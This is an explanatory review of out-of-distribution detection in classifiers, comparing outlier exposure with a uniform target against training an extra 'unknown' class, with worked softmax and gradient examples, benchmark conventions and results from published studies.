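# Training classifiers to recognise unfamiliar inputs: outlier exposure, uniform targets and the extra "unknown" class

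## The problem and the possible training targets

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data when the model is in use. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will eventually receive a picture of an eleventh kind, or of nothing recognisable, and it will normally still return one of its ten labels. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) describe an automated diagnosis system that receives a patient with a disease that was not in its training data. If the system assigns the patient to a familiar disease with high confidence, the resulting treatment could be fatal.

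Inputs are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. In image classification, OOD usually means that an image shows none of the known classes. Research on "open-set recognition" pursues essentially the same goal, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out, but uses its own vocabulary and benchmarks.

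One remedy is to include outliers in the training data. An outlier has no correct label among the known classes, so researchers must choose what output the classifier should learn to give for it. Some add an extra class for "unknown". Others, following a method called Outlier Exposure (OE), keep the original classes and train the classifier to spread its probability for an outlier evenly across them. A common view is that the extra class fails to generalise, because it catches outliers like those in training and misses other kinds. Whether this is true depends on the training target, how one reads the network's outputs and which outliers one tests, so a comparison that changes several of these at once is weak evidence either way.

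### Why softmax leaves no room for "none of these"

A neural classifier for K classes ends in K raw class scores, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The p_k are all positive and sum to one. This design assumes that only the K training classes will ever appear, which is usually called the closed-world assumption (see RBC Borealis' introduction to the field, *Out-of-distribution II*). Because the probabilities sum to one, the largest must be at least 1/K. A ten-class classifier must therefore assign at least 10% to some class even when the input is random static, and the formula allows it to assign much more.

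Softmax also discards information that might have helped to identify unfamiliar inputs, because it depends only on the differences between logits. With the classes cat, dog and truck, logits of (2, 0, 0) and (−8, −10, −10) give the same probabilities, including about 79% for "cat". If a logit measures the evidence for a class, the second input offers hardly any evidence for any of the three.

Ordinary training does not correct this. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ t_k log p_k, where t is the training target, the probability distribution that the network should learn to output. For a labelled photograph of a cat, the target is one-hot, (1, 0, 0), and the loss reduces to −log p_cat. This loss keeps falling as p_cat approaches one, so training pushes the logits apart on ID images. It does not constrain the network's output on other inputs. The network's features may also fail to capture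 what is odd about an outlier. RBC Borealis gives the example of a classifier for jungle, desert and snow that keeps only the average colour of a picture. A white house then looks the same as snow to the classifier, and no later processing can recover the difference.

In practice, ordinary classifiers do better than the algebra suggests. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that they tend to give a lower top probability on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This number, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), became the standard baseline. An input is accepted if its MSP is high enough and rejected otherwise. This method still accepts some unfamiliar inputs, and researchers in the field have put much of their work into improving on it.

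The 1/K floor also matters for calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced OE, counts every class prediction on an outlier as wrong, because the true label is not among the K classes. The right confidence on an outlier is therefore zero, but the top probability of a K-class softmax is always at least 1/K. The paper mentions an extra class as one solution but prefers a simpler one, which is to rescale the top probability p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K) so that a uniform output counts as zero confidence.

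### Three targets for a training outlier

Suppose again that K = 3 and that each training batch contains labelled ID images and training outliers, which are OOD examples used for training. The table gives the targets under the three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Outputs | Target for a dog | Target for a training outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | one softmax over four classes | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
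| Uniform target | one softmax over three classes | (0, 1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Separate yes/no output | softmax over three classes, plus one independent probability of being ID | (0, 1, 0) and 1 | no class target, and 0 |

The extra class, also called a background, reject or abstention class, makes "unknown" one more category for the network to recognise. The loss on an outlier is −log p₄, where p₄ is the probability of this fourth class. The loss doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among cat, dog and truck, so outputs of (0.3, 0, 0, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) give the same loss.

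With the uniform target, the loss on an outlier depends only on how the network divides probability among the known classes. For three classes, the loss is −(1/3)(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃). Its minimum is log 3, about 1.10, when the three probabilities are equal, and an output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) gives a loss of about 2.03. Hendrycks and colleagues add this term to the ordinary classification loss with a weight of 0.5 in their image experiments. They note that the target could follow the class frequencies instead when some classes are much more common than others. Later papers, including *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), often write the term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions. The two versions train the network identically because they differ only by the constant log K, where K is the number of known classes.

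Strictly, outlier exposure (OE) is the general method of training on real, diverse outliers with a loss suited to the detector. The 2018 paper pairs it with the uniform target for ordinary classifiers and, briefly, with a reject class. "OE versus the extra class" is therefore shorthand for a comparison of two training targets, which could use the same outliers.

The separate yes/no output takes no probability from the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues build it as a network with K + 1 outputs, in which K feed the softmax and the last feeds a sigmoid, a function that turns a single number into a probability independently of the others. For K = 3, this network has four outputs, like the extra-class network. The extra-class network normalises all four together, so any probability given to "unknown" has to come out of cat, dog and truck. With the separate output, the two parts have their own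 losses and affect each other only through the layers they share. The yes/no part can also learn from unlabelled ID images, which neither of the other arrangements directly allows.

### The target and the score are separate choices

A training target specifies what the network should output. Deciding when to reject an input also requires a scoring function, which computes a single number from the outputs, and a threshold. Inputs that score at or above the threshold count as ID, and the rest count as OOD.

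The extra-class network's outputs can be scored for familiarity in at least two ways. One score is 1 − p₄, the probability that the input is not unknown. The other is the highest probability among the known classes, which is MSP again. The two scores can rank the same inputs differently, even with no change in training. Suppose the network outputs (0.50, 0.03, 0.02, 0.45) for input A and (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.40) for input B. B is more familiar by 1 − p₄ (0.60 against 0.55), but A is much more familiar by the highest known-class probability (0.50 against 0.20).

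The choice of score can also matter a great deal with the uniform target. Hendrycks and colleagues used outlier exposure to fine-tune a classifier for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, and tested it against images of Gaussian noise. Scored by maximum softmax probability, it ranked a random in-distribution image as more familiar than a random noise image 76.5% of the time. When they scored the same network by how far all its output probabilities, including the small ones, were from uniform, the figure rose to 97.1%. A poor result for an extra class likewise depends on both the target and the score, so we can't tell from that result alone which was at fault.

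### The standard tests

Training and test outliers should come from different datasets, because otherwise the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues, who created the field's shared benchmark, OpenOOD, also require that the two sets have no categories in common. They admit that the first version of OpenOOD broke this rule. They also find that the settings of several published methods were tuned on the test outliers, which is a subtler breach of the separation between training and test data.

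This demand is stricter than the textbook definition of the extra class. In *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) distinguish "known unknown" classes, for which training examples exist, from "unknown unknown" classes, which nobody anticipated. They define learning with a background class as detecting known unknowns, with the same classes in training and test. An extra class could fully meet that definition and still fail on all unknown unknowns, which are the classes that the claim about generalisation concerns.

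Most of the evidence comes from two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, in colour and only 32 × 32 pixels, sorted into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. No class appears in both, so each collection can supply test outliers for the other, though some classes are similar, such as "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100.

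OpenOOD sorts its test outliers into near-OOD images, which resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images, which plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show specific objects. The far group consists of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the known classes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near group.

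The labels "near" and "far" describe the content of these images and do not always match how hard the images are to detect. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier scored by MSP ranks ID above OOD images 88.0% of the time for the near group and 90.7% for the far group. On CIFAR-100, the near group is easier, at 80.3% compared with 77.8% for the far group. The mixture of test images also varies between papers. The 2018 OE tests include artificial noise and computer-generated blobs, which shift an average in a different direction from photographs of unfamiliar objects.

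Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers for their CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman gathered with internet search engines (*Tiny images*, 2007). Both CIFAR sets are separately labelled subsets of this collection, so its pictures match them closely in size and style. They removed the images that appear in CIFAR, but other photographs of cats and trucks remain, so some of the outliers presumably show known classes.

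In mid-2020 the creators withdrew the collection. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* describes racist and sexist labels, including a racial slur on nearly 2,000 images, and non-consensual pornographic pictures. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed automated collection from a list of nouns and explained that the images were too many and too small to inspect reliably by hand. They asked other researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies.

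Bitterwolf and colleagues replace the withdrawn collection with OpenImages, a large public set of photographs, and use the old collection only in an appendix, for comparison with earlier work. OpenOOD supplies a set called TIN-597, which contains the 800 classes of ImageNet, the large photograph collection, that Tiny ImageNet leaves out, minus 203 related to CIFAR. Wan and colleagues still used it in 2026. TIN-597 shares no category with the test sets, but its pictures come from the same source as Tiny ImageNet's, and Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute OE's strong near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 to that resemblance.

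### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

Papers mostly report results as AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution (ID) input scores as more familiar than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. Papers differ on whether they treat ID or OOD inputs as the positive class.

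Imagine a detector that gives 20 ID inputs and 20 outliers the following scores, where higher means more familiar.

| Score | ID inputs | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 18 |

The ID input scores higher than the outlier in 380 of the 400 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 95%. The AUROC is the same whichever group is called positive. Rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect on AUROC or FPR95, because Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that both depend only on the ranking.

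In the 2018 OE paper, outliers are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Catching 19 of the 20 outliers here requires a threshold above 0.7, which also rejects the nine ID inputs at 0.6 and the one at 0.2, giving an FPR95 of 50%.

Wan and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With the same detector and data, a threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs and the outliers at 0.7 and 0.8, so FPR95 is 10%.

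An FPR95 figure from one convention is therefore not comparable with one from the other, and a paper's date does not show which convention it uses. Zhang and colleagues still treat outliers as the positives in 2023. Even a stated definition may not match the figures reported. Wan and colleagues cite the OE paper for their metrics but define FPR95 in the opposite way. Their CIFAR AUROC figures for MSP and OE match OpenOOD's to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, so these baselines appear to come from OpenOOD's runs. If the FPR95 figures printed beside them do too, they follow OpenOOD's convention rather than the one Wan and colleagues state.

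## The case for uniform targets

A uniform target trains the classifier to give every known class the same probability, because there is no reason to prefer one class to another if nothing is known about the input. Outlier Exposure (OE) made this target popular, but two earlier papers had used it to train image classifiers, and one of them compared it with an extra "unknown" class.

### The confidence loss

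Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, wanted to improve detectors that threshold the maximum softmax probability (MSP). They changed how the classifier is trained without changing the detector. Their "confidence loss" adds a second term to the ordinary cross-entropy. This term is the uniform-target loss that OE later used, written as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and multiplied by a weight β.

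No dataset covers every input a classifier might receive, so Lee and colleagues looked for the most useful training outliers. They began with a toy problem in which two classes form two clusters of points on a plane. When they scattered 100 training outliers over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident in areas close to the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide around the clusters, the classifier was confident only where there was labelled data. It was uncertain even in the outer part of the larger square, where there were now no training outliers. They concluded that training a classifier to have low confidence at the edge of the known classes can also lower its confidence farther away.

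For images, they produced such edge cases with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network learns to make images that a discriminator network can't tell from real ones. They added a penalty that steers the generator towards images on which the classifier's output is close to uniform, and trained the generator and classifier alternately. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) images, a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 39.1% of scene photographs, up from 14.0%, and a house-number (SVHN) classifier rejected 98.9%, up from 46.3%.

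These figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran that code on CIFAR-10 with the same settings for every test, the synthetic outliers raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6% and increased the false-alarm rate.

### Digits, letters and another script

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) made the first direct comparison between uniform targets and an extra class. They argued that an extra class forces all outliers into one region of feature space, even those that resemble a known class. Features here are the numbers that the network's last layer combines into logits. They preferred to let an outlier keep some features of a known class, as long as those features are weak.

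"Reducing Network Agnostophobia" introduces the "Entropic Open-Set loss", which is cross-entropy with a uniform target for outliers, and shows how it can produce weak features. If the last layer has no constant terms, each logit is a weighted sum of the features. When all the features are zero, all the logits are zero and the softmax output is uniform, which gives an outlier the lowest possible loss. Other feature vectors can also achieve this, but in the paper's experiment the network moved towards zero. In an ordinary digit classifier, the feature vector had an average length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unfamiliar inputs. After training with uniform targets, the averages were 50.1 and 1.5.

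An input that activates none of the network's features gets a uniform output without any special training, which is a good reason to prefer the uniform target. If the network instead has three known classes and an extra "unknown" class, the same input gets a probability of 1/4 for each of the four. Its highest known-class probability is low, but a detector that measures familiarity as 1 − p₄, where p₄ is the probability of the extra class, would give it a score of 75% and might well accept it.

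In the main experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits and the training outliers were handwritten letters. The test outliers included characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Dhamija and colleagues then repeated the comparison with photographs. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, the training outliers from half of CIFAR-100's broad categories, and the test outliers from the other half and from SVHN. The researchers scored every network by its highest known-class probability, so the results don't show how well the extra class's own probability identifies outliers.

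The table gives the share of known-class images that each network both accepted and classified correctly when its threshold was set to accept 1% of the test outliers.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Extra class | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% |
| Digits | Printed letters (NotMNIST) | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
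| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unused CIFAR-100 categories | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% |

On Devanagari, the uniform target had a large advantage over the extra class, and the gap was wider at stricter thresholds. When the networks could accept only 0.1% of the outliers, those trained with the uniform target kept 87.5% of the digits, while those trained with the extra class kept 44.0%.

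The results on photographs were different. On SVHN, the extra class did better at all four reported thresholds, and the uniform target did worse than training without outliers. On the unused CIFAR-100 categories, the uniform target led by a point or two at strict thresholds and trailed by two points at the loosest one. The size of the feature space may explain the change. The digit network had only two features, so that its feature space could be plotted, while the photograph network had 1,024. A separate region for outliers takes up a much smaller share of the space in 1,024 dimensions than in two.

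On photographs, Dhamija and colleagues regained the advantage over the extra class with a second method, the Objectosphere loss. It keeps the uniform target but also pushes the feature vectors of known classes above a minimum length and shrinks those of outliers towards zero. When they multiplied each class probability by the length of the feature vector, the network kept 54.5% of CIFAR-10 images against SVHN and 43.3% against the unused categories, both higher than with the extra class. The method changes both the loss and the score, so the improvement can't be attributed to the uniform target alone.

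Later accounts omitted these qualifications. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) wrote that the confidence loss and the Objectosphere loss had performed better than a separate output node. That is a fair summary of the Objectosphere results, but Lee and colleagues had mainly compared their confidence loss with ordinary training, and the plain uniform target had performed worse than the extra class on SVHN.

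### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the uniform target and replaced the synthetic outliers with a large, varied collection of real ones. For a classifier with K classes, they minimise

average over ID inputs of −log p_y + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K)(log p₁ + … + log p_K)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and λ is the weight of the outliers, 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

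The procedure takes little extra computation. For CIFAR, the researchers first trained a network in the usual way for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then fine-tuned a copy for ten more epochs on a mixture of labelled images and outliers, with a starting learning rate a hundred times smaller. At test time, the detector is still plain MSP. Training from scratch with outliers worked even better, but took more time and sometimes more memory.

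They also avoided tuning on the test outliers by choosing λ with random noise and damaged copies of the training images, such as pictures cut into 16 tiles and shuffled. They then tested each classifier on eight or nine kinds of outlier. FPR95 in the table measures false alarms on ID images, so lower is better.

| Known classes | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, with OE | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with OE |
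|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

For text, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. The false-alarm rate when the detector catches 90% of outliers fell from 42.4% to 4.9% on newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% on a set of short questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% on film reviews.

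Some of these gains involved outliers unlike those in training. The house-number classifier's training outliers were general web photographs, yet its FPR95 on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The gains were much smaller for some outliers that resembled the known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene tested on 69 other kinds, FPR95 did not improve (87.3% before and 87.5% after).

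More recent results from Wan and colleagues are more modest. On the OpenOOD benchmark, OE's AUROC for CIFAR-10 is 94.8% on near-OOD images and 96.0% on far-OOD images, both more than five points above MSP after ordinary training. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, with the other 800 as training outliers, OE raises near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.5% but lowers far-OOD AUROC from 90.1% to 88.2%.

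All these comparisons are between a network trained on outliers and one that wasn't, so they show that training on outliers often helps, but not how much of the gain comes from the uniform target. Hendrycks and colleagues also used their outliers to train a separate output that estimates confidence, without a uniform target. This lowered its FPR95 from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the outliers themselves.

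### What the OE paper reports about a reject class

The OE paper offers very little evidence against the extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues report that OE also improves classifiers with a reject class, but that these are still "not as competitive as OOD detectors with multiclass outputs". They give no figures for this in the main text or the appendices, and the appendix on calibration only refers back to the same passage. They also don't explain how the detector scored the reject class, and that choice can change the result.

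The same sentence also covers multilabel classifiers, which make a separate yes/no prediction for each class. With OE, a multilabel CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 97.8% for the standard version, so "not as competitive" can describe a gap of less than one point. The gap for the reject class may have been much larger, but the paper gives no figure for it.

In 2026, Wan and colleagues reported results for both OE and OCL, a method that assigns training outliers to an extra class. Across near-OOD and far-OOD tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200 ImageNet classes, OCL has the higher AUROC in five of six comparisons, though by less than a point in three of them. These results don't support a general ranking in OE's favour.

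### The argument from gradients

A stronger argument against the extra class comes from the mathematics of training. A network learns by moving its parameters against the gradient of the loss, so it stops changing once the gradient is close to zero. For an outlier, this happens under different conditions with a uniform target than with an extra class.

Take the uniform target first. Let z_k be the logit of known class k and p_k its probability. The loss on an outlier can be written as

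log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − (z₁ + … + z_K)/K

Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − 1/K. Training therefore lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the logit of any class below it. The gradient is zero only when every p_k equals 1/K, that is, when the logits of all the known classes are equal. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) derive the same expression in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, but use it to score networks that have never trained on outliers.

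With an extra class, the loss on an outlier is −log p_{K+1}. Its derivative is p_k with respect to each known logit and p_{K+1} − 1 with respect to the extra one. If the extra logit is much larger than the others, p_{K+1} is close to one and all of these derivatives are close to zero, so the outlier has little further effect on training, whatever the pattern among the known classes.

Suppose a training outlier produces logits of (4, 1, 0) for the known classes and 6 for the extra class. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 1 and 403.4, so the extra class gets 403.4/461.7, or 87%, and the loss is only 0.14. The first class still has 94% of the remaining probability. Now suppose a new outlier produces the same known logits but lacks whatever raised the extra logit, which drops to 0. The first class then gets 54.6/59.3, or 92%, and the network confidently assigns the outlier to a known class.

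With a uniform target, training would not have settled there. For known logits of (4, 1, 0), the loss is 2.40, well above the minimum of 1.10. The gradient is about (0.60, −0.29, −0.32), so training would keep lowering the first logit and raising the other two.

But the two targets are more alike than the example suggests. The extra class also levels the known logits, because its gradient is largest for the known class with the highest logit. If the outlier loss has the same weight in both cases, a small training step with an extra class closes the gap between two known logits at exactly 1 − p_{K+1} times the speed of a step with a uniform target. The table applies this to known logits of (4, 1, 0).

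| Extra logit | Probability of the extra class | First class's share of the rest | Levelling speed relative to a uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 94% | 98% |
| 6 | 87% | 94% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 94% | 0.3% |

While the network still misclassifies an outlier as a known class, the uniform target and the extra "unknown" class push the known-class logits towards equality at almost the same rate. As the network learns to recognise the outlier, this push weakens with the extra class but not with the uniform target.

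The amount of levelling before that point depends on the network. If training could move the four logits independently, starting from (4, 1, 0, 0), the known logits would fall to about (1.2, 0.4, −0.3) by the time the extra class reached 87%. The first class would then hold 59% of the remaining probability. If the extra logit were back at 0 for a new outlier, the first class would get 50%, which is much less worrying than 92%.

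In a real network the logits share most of their parameters, and training on ID images pushes the known logits apart again. The extra logit also has its own weights, so the network can raise it through one feature that the training outliers share and leave the known logits almost unchanged. The 92% outcome is therefore possible with an extra class, but the gradients don't guarantee it.

### Shortcuts to a uniform output

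The gradient argument also assumes that a network with uniform outputs on the training outliers will have uniform outputs on new ones. The loss guarantees this only for the training outliers.

To see the gap, suppose a network has a unit that equals 1 when an image has some superficial mark of the outlier collection, such as a particular kind of blur, and 0 otherwise. Each known logit is the evidence for that class minus ten times this unit, with negative results set to zero. A training outlier with evidence of (4, 1, 0) then gets logits of (0, 0, 0), so the output is uniform, the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. A new outlier with the same evidence but no blur gets logits of (4, 1, 0), which give the first class a probability of 94%. This is slightly worse than the 92% in the example with the extra class.

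This solution is more complex than raising one new logit, because the cue has to suppress every known class at once, so networks may learn it less often. That is a plausible reason to prefer the uniform target, but it depends on how networks learn in practice, which can't be determined from the gradient formulas.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar problem in their text experiments. Detection was significantly worse when they didn't process the outlier text to look more like the training text. They suggest that the network may find "easy-to-learn cues" that separate the two sources, and so satisfy the objective "in unintended ways".

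Lee and colleagues had already run a clearer test, in which they trained one classifier on SVHN with only CIFAR-10 as outliers and another on CIFAR-10 with only SVHN as outliers. Both used the uniform target. The table gives the share of test outliers that each classifier rejected while accepting 95% of ID images, after ordinary training and after training with the confidence loss.

| Test outliers | SVHN classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
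|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training outliers | 47.4% → 99.9% | 13.7% → 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% → 100.0% | 13.6% → 9.9% |
| Scene photographs (LSUN) | 46.3% → 100.0% | 14.0% → 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1% → 100.0% | 2.8% → 3.3% |

The SVHN classifier generalised almost perfectly. The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject nearly every house number but became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. Lee and colleagues put this down to the training outliers, which didn't cover the other test sets. Critics attribute this failure to the extra class, but here it happened with a uniform target.

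Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their digit experiments. Training on letters as outliers protected the network against photographs, but training on photographs did not protect it against letters. In their explanation, letters share many features with digits, while photographs are so easy to tell from digits that the network learns little from them about harder cases.

OE can also fail to improve detection of distant outliers when the training outliers are photographs of objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an OE experiment on CIFAR-10 using TIN-597, OpenOOD's set of training outliers. Detection improved on most of the benchmarks with unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because the digits differ so much from natural images.

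These experiments show that a uniform target can fail to generalise, but none of them trained an extra-class network on the same badly matched outliers, so they don't show whether an extra class would have failed more often.

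## The case for an explicit unknown class

The main theoretical argument for an extra class is that a network can give a uniform output on every training outlier and still be very confident on inputs far from all the training data. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to the confidence loss of Lee and colleagues and recommended a "reject" class instead, because it can confine the known classes to bounded regions around their training data.

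### Confidence far from the data

The argument applies to ReLU networks, which include most standard image classifiers. A ReLU network combines weighted sums with the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

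Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray from the origin. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one of them and never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

z_k = α s_k + a_k

where s_k is the slope of that logit along the ray and a_k is a constant. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes j and k is therefore

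p_j / p_k = exp(α(s_j − s_k) + a_j − a_k)

If class k has the largest slope, this ratio shrinks towards zero for every other class j, whatever the constants are, so p_k approaches one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no two logits have identical linear parts in any region. They consider this condition very weak because ordinary training would hardly ever produce such a tie.

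Suppose a network has three known classes whose logits along some ray are 0.1(α − 10), 0 and −0.1(α − 10) from α = 10 onward. A training outlier at α = 10 gets three equal logits, so it already meets the uniform target. Suppose we then add an extra class whose logit is 3 at that point and grows with a slope of either 0.2 or 0.05. The table shows what happens farther along the ray.

| α | Three classes: probability of the first class | Extra class with slope 0.2: probability of "unknown" | Extra class with slope 0.05: probability of "unknown" |
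|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 87% | 87% |
| 50 | 98% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 100 | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 18% |

With the steeper extra logit, the network assigns more probability to the unknown class as the distance grows. With the shallower one, the first known class eventually becomes more probable than the unknown class and has 82% of the probability at α = 100. Both extra-class networks have the same loss on the outlier at α = 10, so training on that outlier alone does not favour the steeper slope.

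The extra class still has an advantage here. Without one, a network's output stays uniform along the whole ray only if all its slopes are exactly equal, and almost any small change in the weights would make them unequal. An extra class only needs the largest slope, and it usually still has the largest after such a change. Vernekar and colleagues hope that placing outliers all around the known classes will push training towards such a solution, but they say they can't guarantee it.

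Hein and colleagues drew a different practical lesson from their theorem and dismissed a "reject option" as a remedy. But they describe that option as a way to avoid decisions when the classifier is uncertain, and far along a ray the classifier is confident. A trained extra class has its own slope along the ray, so that objection does not apply to it. Their own remedy keeps the uniform target and applies it to noise images altered to make the network as confident as possible.

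The theorem also requires an unbounded input space. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so multiplying a photograph by 1,000 does not produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. A network may still become overconfident within the permitted range if one logit rises far enough above the others, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

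Vernekar and colleagues tested the idea on two clusters of points in a plane, centred 20 units apart. They placed training outliers close to the clusters and took test outliers from a square 100 units wide. The network with a uniform target was highly confident on many distant test points, while the network with a reject class labelled the test outliers as unknown. When they spread the training outliers over the whole square, both networks worked well and neither was clearly better.

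Lee and colleagues had seen the opposite in a very similar toy problem, where a classifier trained with outliers only near the clusters stayed uncertain throughout the larger square. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because it describes a limit and the square is finite. The ReLU argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that uncertainty at the edge of the data will always spread outwards, but it is weaker against OE, whose varied outliers come from many parts of image space. Vernekar and colleagues concede that the choice of target is arbitrary in that case under their theory.

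### Surrounding the known classes

A reject class can bound the known classes only if the training outliers leave no large gaps around those classes. Lee and colleagues tried a reject class with their generated images and found it worse. Vernekar and colleagues suspect gaps were the reason. When they trained the same kind of generator on simple clusters, it produced points near the clusters but missed parts of the boundary.

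A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), replaced this generator with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them. The autoencoder supplied two kinds of outlier. Some were training images changed slightly in directions that the autoencoder does not use, which mostly altered the background. Others came from the edge of the compressed space, beyond 95% of the training data, and showed distorted objects. A few samples were enough in practice. Covering every unused direction would take many more, because a digit image has 784 pixels and the autoencoder used eight numbers, which leaves 776 directions around each training image.

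The known classes were handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table compares this method's AUROC with that of Lee and colleagues' confidence loss.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Uniform target, earlier generator | Extra class, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | Handwritten letters | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| All clothing | Digits | 67.0% | 98.7% |
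| All clothing | Handwritten letters | 61.1% | 97.9% |
| Five kinds of clothing | The other five kinds | 89.5% | 92.5% |

The gains are very large when the outliers come from another dataset but small when they are unseen classes from the same dataset. For digits 5–9, an ordinary classifier trained without outliers did slightly better than either method, with an AUROC of 94.2% using MSP.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the extra class, since the target and the outliers changed together. Vernekar and colleagues take the gains as evidence that their outliers cover the boundary better. They also tuned the clothing classifier on handwritten letters, which biases that row upward. They reported whichever of two scores worked better, which was usually the extra class's probability but for digits 0–4 was the highest known-class probability.

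### An abstention class for photographs and text

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, challenged the view that a rejection class is ineffective. They gave 100,000 random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images the label K + 1, trained a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, and scored each input by the probability the classifier assigned to this "abstention class". The method has no separate outlier weight to tune.

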